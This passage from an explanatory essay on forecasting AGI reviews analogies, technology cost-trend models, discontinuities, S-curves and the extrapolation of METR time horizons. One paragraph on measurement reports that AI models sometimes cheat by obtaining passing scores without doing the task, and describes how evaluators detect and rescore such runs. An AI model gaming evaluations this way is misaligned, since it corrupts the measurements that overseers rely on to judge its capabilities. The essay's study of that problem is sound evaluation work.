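| Ford's Model T to the 3 million horses of 1960 | 52 years | 2064 | 2074 |

The dates span more than half a century, and one has already passed. They also refer to different events, so their average would have no clear meaning. The first row is about an invention and could in principle date AGI, while the other two are about how long an existing technology took to spread. Human evolution offers no usable timescale, and forecasters who compare AI hardware with the brain's computing power are building a causal model instead of drawing an analogy.

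Treating ChatGPT as the equivalent of splitting the atom gives a date of 2029, the only date between now and the end of 2036. By 1939 physicists knew which reaction they needed and could measure its main quantities. To use the 2029 date, a forecaster would have to show that AI researchers in 2022 were equally close to knowing what AGI requires, and would then be relying on that argument rather than on the analogy.

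## How reliable is it to extend a technology's past trend?

A forecaster can estimate a date by extending a technology's own trend, whereas an analogy requires using another technology's timescale. Many technologies also have long records of falling costs, so researchers can check how well extending those trends would have worked. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for 53 technologies, from transistors to milk.

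Farmer and Lafond start from Moore's law. Its best-known form is the prediction by Gordon Moore, a founder of the chipmaker Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. They use the name for a more general rule, that a technology's cost falls by roughly the same percentage each year. The percentage differs widely between technologies.

### A random walk with drift

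The obvious way to extend a trend is to plot past costs on a logarithmic scale, fit a straight line to them and extend the line. A forecaster who does this treats every departure from the line as temporary. If a shortage makes solar panels expensive this year, they expect the price to return to the line.

Farmer and Lafond assume instead that such shocks last. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, called the drift, plus a random shock:

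log cost next year = log cost this year + drift + shock

In a random walk with drift, the forecaster starts from the latest cost and applies the average yearly change so far. The drift is that average change, measured in the natural logarithm of cost. A drift of −0.10 means that the cost falls by about 10% in a typical year, and a drift of −0.50 means that it falls by about 39%. On average, this method gave more accurate forecasts than a fitted line, especially a few years ahead.

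The method also tells the forecaster how large an error to expect:

expected squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, m is the number of yearly changes in the data, and τ is the number of years ahead. The error is in natural logarithms, so an error of 0.7 means the forecast is wrong by a factor of e^0.7, or about two.

The τ in the last bracket represents future shocks, which accumulate year by year. The τ²/m represents error in the estimated drift. An average over m noisy years will be slightly wrong, and that error repeats in every year of the forecast. The two terms are equal when the forecast looks as far ahead as the data go back, and beyond that point the drift error contributes more to the expected squared error. The fraction (m − 1)/(m − 3) accounts for having to estimate K as well. It doubles the expected squared error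 if m is 5 but adds only 6% if m is 37.

Transistors had a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24. The table shows the formula's results for these values, with one standard deviation as the typical error.

| Years ahead | Median fall in cost | Typical error with 37 years of data | Typical error with 5 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12-fold | factor of 1.8 | factor of 2.9 |
| 10 | 148-fold | factor of 2.4 | factor of 6.4 |
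| 20 | 22,000-fold | factor of 3.9 | factor of 30 |

A forecaster with 37 years of data would therefore expect the cost to fall by a factor of about 62 to 358 over the next ten years. With only five years of data, the range widens to a factor of 23 to about 950.

These errors look less serious when the goal is to predict a date. Transistor costs fell by a factor of 2.4 in under two years, and by a factor of 6.4 in less than four. When costs fall quickly, a forecaster can be badly wrong about the cost in a given year but only a few years off in predicting when it will reach a given level.

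The same arithmetic applies to one part of the 2036 question, the affordability that Davidson's definition requires. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a program could do an accountant's whole job but cost fifty times an accountant's salary to run. If its running cost then behaved like the cost of transistors, it would match the salary after about eight years. A forecaster with 37 years of data would put the chance of this happening by the end of 2036 at about 89%, and one with five years of data would put it at about 77%. If the cost fell only as fast as the price of solar panels did, it would take about 39 years. These estimates all assume that the program exists.

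### Testing the method on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on past data. Starting from each possible year in each technology's record, they estimated the drift from only the previous five yearly changes, then forecast the cost in every later year for which they had data. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

The errors grew with the forecasting horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to autocorrelation, meaning that good years for a technology tend to follow other good years. When they added one number to the model to account for this, the predicted errors matched the actual ones. For a ten-year transistor forecast based on 37 years of data, the addition raises the typical error from a factor of 2.4 to about 3.3.

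This match arises partly because Farmer and Lafond chose the number (0.63) to fit the hindcast errors. When they estimated it from each technology's own record, the average was only about 0.25, and their tests rejected that value. A single number could hardly have matched the errors at twenty different horizons if the model were badly wrong, but forecasters should treat the calculated ranges as approximate.

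Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, although few records are long enough to test this. Using more years of data improved the forecasts, at least up to 16 years, which suggests that the typical technology's drift was fairly stable.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a selected group of technologies. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and used the complete records to drop 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including petrol, cane sugar and nuclear electricity. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known that nuclear electricity would get more expensive, and for several decades experts' forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. The hindcasts therefore show how well trends continue in technologies that did improve, but are much less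 informative about whether a promising new technology will improve at all. Davidson's list of successful inventions has the same weakness.

Most of the 53 technologies are industrial chemicals, and many of their records end by 1972. Only five technologies had a drift stronger than −0.12: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Technologies that improved faster tended to have noisier trends, with K about 0.08 higher on average for each additional 0.10 of yearly improvement. The five fastest are the relevant comparison for a forecaster who expects AI to keep improving quickly, but they are too few to show much about how often such fast trends fail.

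Finally, nearly all the data measure costs and prices, not abilities. A tonne of polyethylene was much the same product in 1970 as in 1960, so a fall in its cost is easy to interpret. But televisions improved as they became cheaper, and Farmer and Lafond say that such changes in quality probably made their forecasts less accurate. The problem is worse for measures of ability, because whether one AI system is twice as capable as another depends on which tasks the tester chooses.

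### The solar forecast, thirteen years later

Farmer and Lafond also forecast the future price of solar panels. Panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, and over the previous 33 years their price had a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. The model gives a median price for 2026 of about $0.22 in 2013 dollars. The range within one standard deviation of the median, allowing for autocorrelation, is about $0.09 to $0.53.

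The cheapest common type of solar panel in Europe sold for an average of $0.128 per watt in September 2026, according to PV Tech's *European PV module prices inch downwards in September* (2026). US inflation has totaled roughly 40% since 2013, so this is about $0.09 in 2013 dollars. The Chinese export price of $0.109 in pv magazine's *Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure* (2026) is about $0.08 in 2013 dollars.

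Panels in Europe now cost about 40% of the median forecast, at the bottom of the one-standard-deviation range. The model gave roughly a one in seven chance of a price that low. A planner who used the whole range would have been prepared for today's price, which the median greatly overestimated.

The result also depends on where the buyer lives. S&P Global (2026) puts the American price, including import duties, at about $0.34 per watt, or about $0.24 in 2013 dollars, which is very close to the median forecast. European prices are probably the better comparison, because Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) uses them to extend the same long series beyond 2009.

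A single month can be a poor starting point for a forecast. pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026) reports that Chinese panel prices rose by more than 30% between mid-December 2025 and late January 2026, while the market reacted to the removal of export rebates and to more expensive solar cells. Random-walk forecasts that started from the late January price would all have been more than 30% higher than those that started from the mid-December price. Starting from a yearly average reduces this problem.

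### Does cost depend on time or on production?

Moore's law relates a technology's cost to time, while an older rule, Wright's law, relates it to production experience. Theodore Wright observed in 1936 that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated that the cost of solar panels falls by about 23% per doubling.

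In hindcasts for 51 of the same technologies, Lafond and colleagues found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's law, even though it uses information about production as well as past costs. Most of its advantage was at the longest horizons, where there are few forecasts to compare. The test also favoured Wright's law because it used actual future production, which a real forecaster would have had to predict.

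The two rules give similar forecasts because production usually grows exponentially too. Total solar production doubled about every 2.2 years, so a 23% fall in price per doubling works out at about 11% a year, which is also what a forecaster would get from the price trend alone. Good and bad years for production make little difference because the running total smooths them out.

If production fluctuates a lot, Wright's law and Moore's law can differ, and Wright's law should do better if it is correct. The evidence is mixed. Wright's law fitted the cost of titanium sponge, a raw form of the metal, better than Moore's law did, with yearly noise of 0.075 instead of 0.099. For laser diodes, whose production grew the most erratically, it fitted worse (0.227 against 0.202).

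The choice of rule matters more to a government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels. A subsidy will make costs fall sooner if they depend on how many panels are produced, but not if they depend only on the passage of time. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established that production causes costs to fall, despite the strong correlation between the two. Lower costs may also increase production, because cheaper panels sell better.

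Davidson measured effort towards AGI in calendar years, researcher-years or compute. If effort drives progress, extending a trend by calendar year underestimates progress when spending accelerates and overestimates it when spending stalls.

### How often do trends break?

The random-walk model allows for bad luck but not for an invention that achieves a century of progress at once. AI Impacts looked for such events in 37 trends, including the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the price of books. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises the results.

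For each new record, AI Impacts extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential, whichever seemed to fit better, and calculated how many years that trend would have taken to reach the new level. If a record had been rising by one metre a year and a new structure added 150 metres, the jump would equal 150 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts counted any jump of at least ten years as a discontinuity and any of at least a hundred as a large one.

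AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* lists 88 discontinuities from 63 events, and 39 of the discontinuities were large. In most cases the earlier trend was too short or irregular for the jump to be very surprising. Grace judged that only 15 events clearly departed from the earlier trend, and that ten of these caused large jumps. The table gives five of the ten.

| Event | Measure | Change |
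|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | From 13 to 62.5 metres |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | From about 1 mile to 25 miles |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers crossing the Atlantic | About four times the fastest liner |
| First intercontinental missiles, late 1950s | Time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York | From about 14 hours to 24 minutes |
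| New ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | From about 30 to over 90 kelvin |

On average, a trend had 0.001 clear, large jumps per year, or about a 1% chance per decade. This rate is probably too high for an ordinary technology, because AI Impacts mostly investigated trends that people already suspected of jumping. But it may be too low for the present, because nine of the ten events happened after 1850 and some of the records go back thousands of years. Grace also says that much of the data is unreliable and the results involved many judgements, though she would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three clear cases.

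If the 1% figure is even roughly right, ordinary drift and noise are much more likely than a large jump to make a ten-year forecast fail. For transistors, even with 37 years of data, the formula gives about a one in three chance that the forecast will be wrong by more than a factor of 2.4 after ten years.

Jumps were also more common in features of products, such as a ship's size, than in other measures, such as overall performance or value for money. Grace found an average of 4.6 discontinuities in each of the 16 product features, compared with 0.7 in each of the other 22 measures. (The totals in her article vary between 37 and 38.) For example, the first transatlantic telegraph in 1858 greatly reduced the time needed to send a short message, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words.

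People usually work hardest on what they most want from a product, so they have probably already found the easy improvements. This supports Christiano's argument that AI companies would find large gains in usefulness early instead of all at once. AI Impacts found that progress in computer chess was very smooth. The neural network that won the image-recognition contest in 2012 was only a few years ahead of the previous trend, although that trend was short.

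Some jumps came from smooth progress towards a threshold. Aeroplanes gradually gained speed and range after 1903, but they could not break the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were far faster than ships. A forecaster could have seen the change coming by following the range of aeroplanes, but not by following only the speed of liners. AGI might produce a similar jump in the number of whole jobs that software can do, because a program that can do 95% of an accountant's tasks still cannot replace the accountant.

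A jump can also mark the start of faster progress. In 15 of the trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a forecaster who sees a clear jump should not assume that progress will continue from the new level at the old rate.

### Seeing an S-curve before it bends

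Growth can also slow without a sudden break. An S-curve at first looks almost exactly like an exponential, as the earlier table showed, and Farmer and Lafond's model can be used to roughly estimate how long a forecaster might have to wait to tell them apart. Suppose a performance measure initially doubles every two years, a drift of 0.35, and has yearly shocks as large as those of transistors. Its average growth over five years then has a standard error of 0.24/√5, or about 0.11. For the slowdown to exceed two standard errors, growth would have to fall by about 0.21, more than 60% of its initial rate. In an S-curve like the one in that table, where growth slows in proportion to the share of the ceiling reached, that happens only after the measure has passed 60% of its ceiling. The curve starts to flatten at 50%, so the forecaster would get clear statistical evidence of the slowdown only after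 it was well under way.

A longer period would reduce the noise but also mix the slowdown with earlier years of fast growth. This is why forecasters often miss the end of a trend, such as the long rise in processor clock speeds.

Two trends in the same industry can behave differently, as they have in solar power. Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar panels and also extended the growth in solar energy production, which suggested that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential. In 2024 solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity makes up only about a fifth of the energy people use, so the extrapolation will be far too high. But an International Energy Agency scenario in which solar panels supplied 16% of electricity by 2050 now looks too low. Panel prices, meanwhile,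 fell faster than their past trend.

A forecaster who can work out a technology's ceiling can predict a slowdown before it appears in the data. Solar power, for example, cannot supply more than 100% of the world's energy. Other ceilings are less certain. Physicists understood a theory published in 1957 to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, and until 1986 the record stayed below that level. A forecaster would have had a good scientific reason to draw an S-curve with a ceiling of 30 kelvin, but by 1988 new materials had raised the record to about 125 kelvin.

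### When the choice of curve decides the forecast

Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies that extended trends in technology. They note that forecasters have no generally accepted best method, and that success depends on choosing a suitable curve. This choice sometimes influences the forecast more than the data do.

The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships fitted a hyperbola better, a curve that rises faster and faster until it reaches infinity at a definite date, in this case in the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Ship size did not keep following the curve, and by many measures it took about forty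 years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

World output poses the same problem on a much larger scale. It has grown by roughly 3% a year in recent decades. At that rate, it would be about a third larger by the end of 2036 and not quite twice as large by 2047. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* observes that output over the last 10,000 years looks like a hyperbola instead. The difference between the two curves is whether growth depends on the size of the economy:

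growth rate = a × output^b

If b is 0, the growth rate is constant and output grows exponentially. If b is 0.5, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 41%, so the next doubling takes 71% as long. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the next three take about 14, 10 and 7. Infinitely many doublings fit into about 68 years, at which point output becomes infinite.

We might expect b to be above 0 because a larger economy can support more people who have ideas, and those ideas make the economy grow faster. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman fitted a model of this kind, with random shocks, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In the fitted model, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047.

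Roodman does not think output can become infinite, so the curve must fail at some point, but growth could still speed up greatly before then. Recent history is evidence against such a speed-up, because world growth has been slower since the early 1970s than in the decades just before, and slower than his model predicts. A supporter could reply that fifty years is a short time in a record of twelve thousand, and that growth has paused before. The disagreement is partly about how much weight to give recent data, and how well the curve fits cannot settle that.

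Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) questions the early data. Estimates of population and output before about 1500 are largely guesswork, yet the case for hyperbolic growth depends on growth accelerating gradually throughout that period. Garfinkel argues that the history is also compatible with slow growth until a single large change around the industrial revolution. If that change was a one-off, it gives no reason to expect another acceleration this century. Hanson fitted another pattern to much the same history, a series of separate exponential eras.

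Part of Roodman's case survives this criticism. If the world had about 450 million people in 1500 and somewhere between one million and ten million in 10,000 BC, population growth averaged between about 0.03% and 0.05% a year, which is extremely slow despite the tenfold uncertainty about the starting population. But these averages don't show whether growth was faster in 1000 AD than in 5000 BC. A hyperbola requires growth to accelerate steadily between such dates, and this is where the data are weakest.

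Even Roodman's curve is only indirectly useful for the 2036 question. His median date, 2047, is about a decade after the deadline, and it is for an explosion in output, not the invention of AGI. If AGI were the only possible cause of such an explosion, it would have to arrive before then, but we couldn't tell from the history of world output how long before.

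## How far can the current trends in AI be extended?

World output is only loosely connected to AGI, so forecasters have looked for a series that measures what AI systems can do. The one they extend most often is the time horizon estimated by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The longest horizon rose from about four minutes in March 2023 to about a working week in September 2026. Forecasters can easily calculate when this growth would reach tasks that take a person a year, but the date depends on which part of the series they extend. The projection also covers only long software tasks, so its date may not be the date of AGI.

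### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers now:

1. assemble self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically;
2. pay professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and average the times of those who succeed;
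3. run each AI model on every task six times;
4. fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve has this form, using the natural logarithm on the left:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. A more capable model has a higher α, and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon the right-hand side is zero, so t = 2^(α/β). On this curve, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a β of 0.7 has an 80% chance of success on four-hour tasks and a 33% chance on 32-hour tasks.

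A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. METR found that GPT-5, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The table lists some of the leading models. Most of the values come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information.

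| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week, on a newer set of tasks |

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the trend with more long tasks. The doubling time was about 207 days over 2019–2025, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. The choice of window matters because doubling every 207 days means 3.4-fold growth in a year, while doubling every 89 days means 17-fold growth.

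METR updated the series in November 2026 with a new round of tests, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months.

The months between the two updates provide a small test of extrapolation. Extending the trend from Opus 4.5's five hours to early September 2026 gives about 13 hours if the doubling time is 207 days and about 45 hours if it is 89 days. GPT-6 Astra's working week is much closer to 45 hours.

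Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had tried to allow for both possibilities. In January she forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March, Opus 4.6 had made that forecast look much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Nine months is a short test, but it is evidence against trusting the longest window simply because it contains the most data.

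### From sixteen hours to a working year

A person works about 2,000 hours in a year, which is 125 times Mythos Preview's 16 hours, or about seven doublings. Seven doublings from March 2026 would end in late 2027 if each takes 89 days, in mid-2028 if each takes four months, and in early 2030 if each takes 207 days. The 16 hours is a lower bound, so the actual dates may be earlier.

A forecaster could also require longer tasks or greater reliability. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that software engineers may oversee projects lasting months or years. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Nobody has measured a 99% horizon, and METR says that doing so would take many more tasks, most of them very short. If the curve with a β of 0.7 held that far, Mythos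 Preview's 99% horizon would be about ten minutes.

| Required horizon | Success rate | Doublings needed | At 89 days | At four months | At 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 50% | 3.4 | Early 2027 | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 50% | 7.0 | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 50% | 10.3 | Autumn 2028 | Summer 2029 | Early 2032 |
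| Working year | 80% | 9.0 | Spring 2028 | Early 2029 | Spring 2031 |
| Working year | 99% | 13.5 | Summer 2029 | Autumn 2030 | Late 2033 |

Requiring tasks ten times as long delays the date by ten months to two years, and requiring 99% reliability delays it by up to four years. Every date in the table still falls before the end of 2036. A 50% horizon of a working year would arrive after 2036 only if the doubling time averaged more than 18 months from March 2026 onwards, over four times the recent figure.

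The calculation assumes that the measurements are sound and that growth continues, and critics have challenged both assumptions.

### How good are the measurements?

METR has few long tasks for testing models. Of the 228 tasks it used in January, only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. To locate a model's horizon, testers also need many tasks that the model fails, and the best models now fail few. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings. Lee reports that David Rein of METR has stressed how noisy the latest results are. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

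Models also sometimes cheat by getting a passing score without doing the task. METR searches for such runs both automatically and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones before deciding whether to change the score. Suppose a model appears to pass 60% of its attempts at ten-hour tasks, but one in six of those passes involved cheating. Its true success rate is 50%, so its horizon is ten hours, not longer. Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of these scoring decisions can noticeably change the estimate for a leading model.

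The human times are uncertain too. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's sample of people is very small and biased. A pseudonymous LessWrong author tested how much such problems matter in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026). A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. That would shift the dates in the table by four to eight months. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the horizons equally doesn't change the slope of the trend. The author could not rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people. This would be a more serious problem, because the long tasks would look shorter than they are and the doubling time would be wrong as well.

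Even if human completion times were measured perfectly, equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated from the data how hard tasks of each length are for AI. They found that difficulty barely rises between two minutes and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

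Between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in 2024, the best models passed through a range of time horizons where growth required little improvement in the models, so trends that start in those years include some of this easier growth. It doesn't explain the recent speed, because the horizon doubled about every 100 days beyond that range, from o1's 40 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours.

### An S-curve fitted to the same data

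In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the same series might be about to level off. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. On their curve, growth had already started to slow after an inflection point on 6 June 2025, although METR had seen no sign of a slowdown.

Ge and colleagues do not state the curve's ceiling, but this type of S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point. The best model available in June 2025, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, which implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. The simple S-curve failed almost immediately. In December 2025, before the paper appeared, METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at about five hours. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours, and even the bottom of its wide confidence interval is above four.

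The second model from Ge and colleagues multiplies two S-curves, one for an AI system's basic ability and one for reasoning, which means training the system to work through a problem in steps before answering. In this account, basic ability began to level off in late 2024, and reasoning then kept overall growth going. They prove that a product of several staggered S-curves can look like one continuing exponential until the last of them flattens. An exponential trend in AI could then be a series of separate breakthroughs, and extending it would mean assuming that another will follow.

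Their fitted version put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026. It stayed close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks, and doubling it every seven months gives only about seven hours by that July. Mythos Preview's horizon was already at least twice that long in March. The November update also found no break in the trend. The predicted levels were therefore too low, but a few months of later data cannot show whether reasoning will run out as a source of growth.

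The simple S-curve looked convincing because its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues measured errors in horizon length itself, while METR fitted its line to the logarithm of horizon length. When errors are in hours or minutes, a small percentage error on GPT-5 counts for more than a tenfold error on GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds, so the latest few models determined the fit. Ge and colleagues say the comparison is unfair and that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to replace it.

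They were right that the data could not rule out a plateau, for the reasons given earlier about S-curves. METR rejects S-curves because small changes in the early data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to trust any particular estimate, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

### A second measure of progress

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems by combining many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score. Examiners use a similar method to compare students who took different exams. A model gets more credit for passing tests that other strong models fail, and the index uses models that took both an old test and a new one to put the two tests on a common scale.

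Such links are useful because models soon score nearly full marks on any single benchmark, and their results then no longer show which is better. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can forecast how the models of 2035 will score on today's benchmarks, since a test hard enough to challenge those models does not exist yet. METR's tasks have the same weakness. METR published the expanded set in January 2026, and by May it could no longer use the set to measure the best model reliably.

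The leading score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam finds that five points correspond to about one doubling of the 80% time horizon. On that conversion, the two rates imply doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months, close to METR's 3.6.

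This agreement is mildly reassuring, because the index covers much more than METR's tasks. But the conversion comes from the same models that METR tested, so the two series are not independent. The index also has no natural units, so a forecaster who predicts a score for 2036 still cannot say which score would amount to AGI.

### Can the inputs keep growing?

Companies have spent rapidly increasing amounts on this progress. The cost of the largest training runs rose roughly tenfold in two years, from more than $100 million for GPT-4 in 2022 to about $1 billion in 2024. At that pace, the largest runs would cost $10 billion in 2026, $100 billion in 2028 and $1 trillion in 2030. By 2034 they would cost $100 trillion each, nearly the whole world's current annual output. Spending growth must therefore slow well before 2036.

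Electricity sets a similar limit. The largest data-centre sites now draw about one gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. If this demand doubled every year, one site would need eight gigawatts in 2029, which would be difficult but conceivable. In 2036 it would need about 1,000 gigawatts, more than a quarter of the electricity the world uses today.

These limits are more likely to interrupt a slow trend than a fast one. With a doubling time of four months or less, the horizon reaches a working year by mid-2028, when the largest training run would cost about $100 billion. With a doubling time of 207 days, it does not reach that length until 2030, and spending would have to grow for two more years, which investors may refuse to fund. More efficient chips and algorithms could reduce the cost, but a forecaster who extends the slower trend cannot assume that its inputs will grow as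 they did in 2019–2025.

The recent speed-up may also have a temporary cause. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from whether its answers were right. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of training. If its share rises from 1% to 50% of training compute while the total quadruples, the compute used for it grows 200-fold. The share can't rise fifty-fold again, so after that reinforcement learning can grow little faster than the total. If it caused most of the speed-up since 2024, the doubling time could drift back towards seven months even while spending kept rising.

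AI systems that help with AI research could instead speed up the trends. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises METR's 11-week examination of internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

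Outsiders cannot check that guess properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The result also depends partly on unreleased models. Zvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could be consistent with a single jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration, whereas METR concluded that extra computing power was not the cause. Until more of the evidence is public, a forecaster has reason to allow for faster growth but little basis for choosing a particular rate.

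### From a time horizon to AGI

A model with a 2,000-hour horizon could finish about half of the well-specified software projects that take a skilled newcomer a year. Each project would have to be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. The model would therefore have to find and correct its own mistakes over a very long project, and its success would be strong evidence against the view that AI can only do short, simple tasks.

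Davidson's definition of AGI requires much more breadth. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended the time-horizon measure to other kinds of work, such as self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Closing a tenfold gap in horizon takes another 3.3 doublings.

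METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. The people METR timed could tell exactly what counted as success, and they knew as little about each project as a new hire would. An employee who already knows the project may do the same work much faster. When METR judged models' work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring, the models performed substantially worse.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some idea of this gap in the work of the company's own researchers. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that its AI agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to these figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths for the two groups, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon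 is still far below a working week, but it doubled about every five months.

The same rough fit suggests that reliability improved much less. It puts the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, although these estimates extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figures for impossible tasks and faulty tools and also got 16 minutes, and got nine minutes for similar data from Google. Horizons projected from Epoch's index are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam concludes that the gap between performance on benchmarks and on real work is growing.

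If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would delay reaching a given horizon by only five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. A widening gap would lengthen the delay. But OpenAI warns that its researchers may have delegated different tasks as the agents improved. If they delegated harder work in October than in March, the success rates would understate the agents' progress.

Cost is a separate obstacle, because AGI, as Davidson defines it, must cost no more than a person. METR tried to measure this with a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. People spent roughly $2,500 worth of effort for each 1% improvement in speed. METR then estimated the largest budget at which an AI agent would still achieve more than people given the same money. Its estimates for six models ranged from $0 to $3,300.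 At METR's assumed pay of $150 an hour, $3,300 buys only 22 hours of human work, so the AI's cost advantage ended far short of a year of human work.

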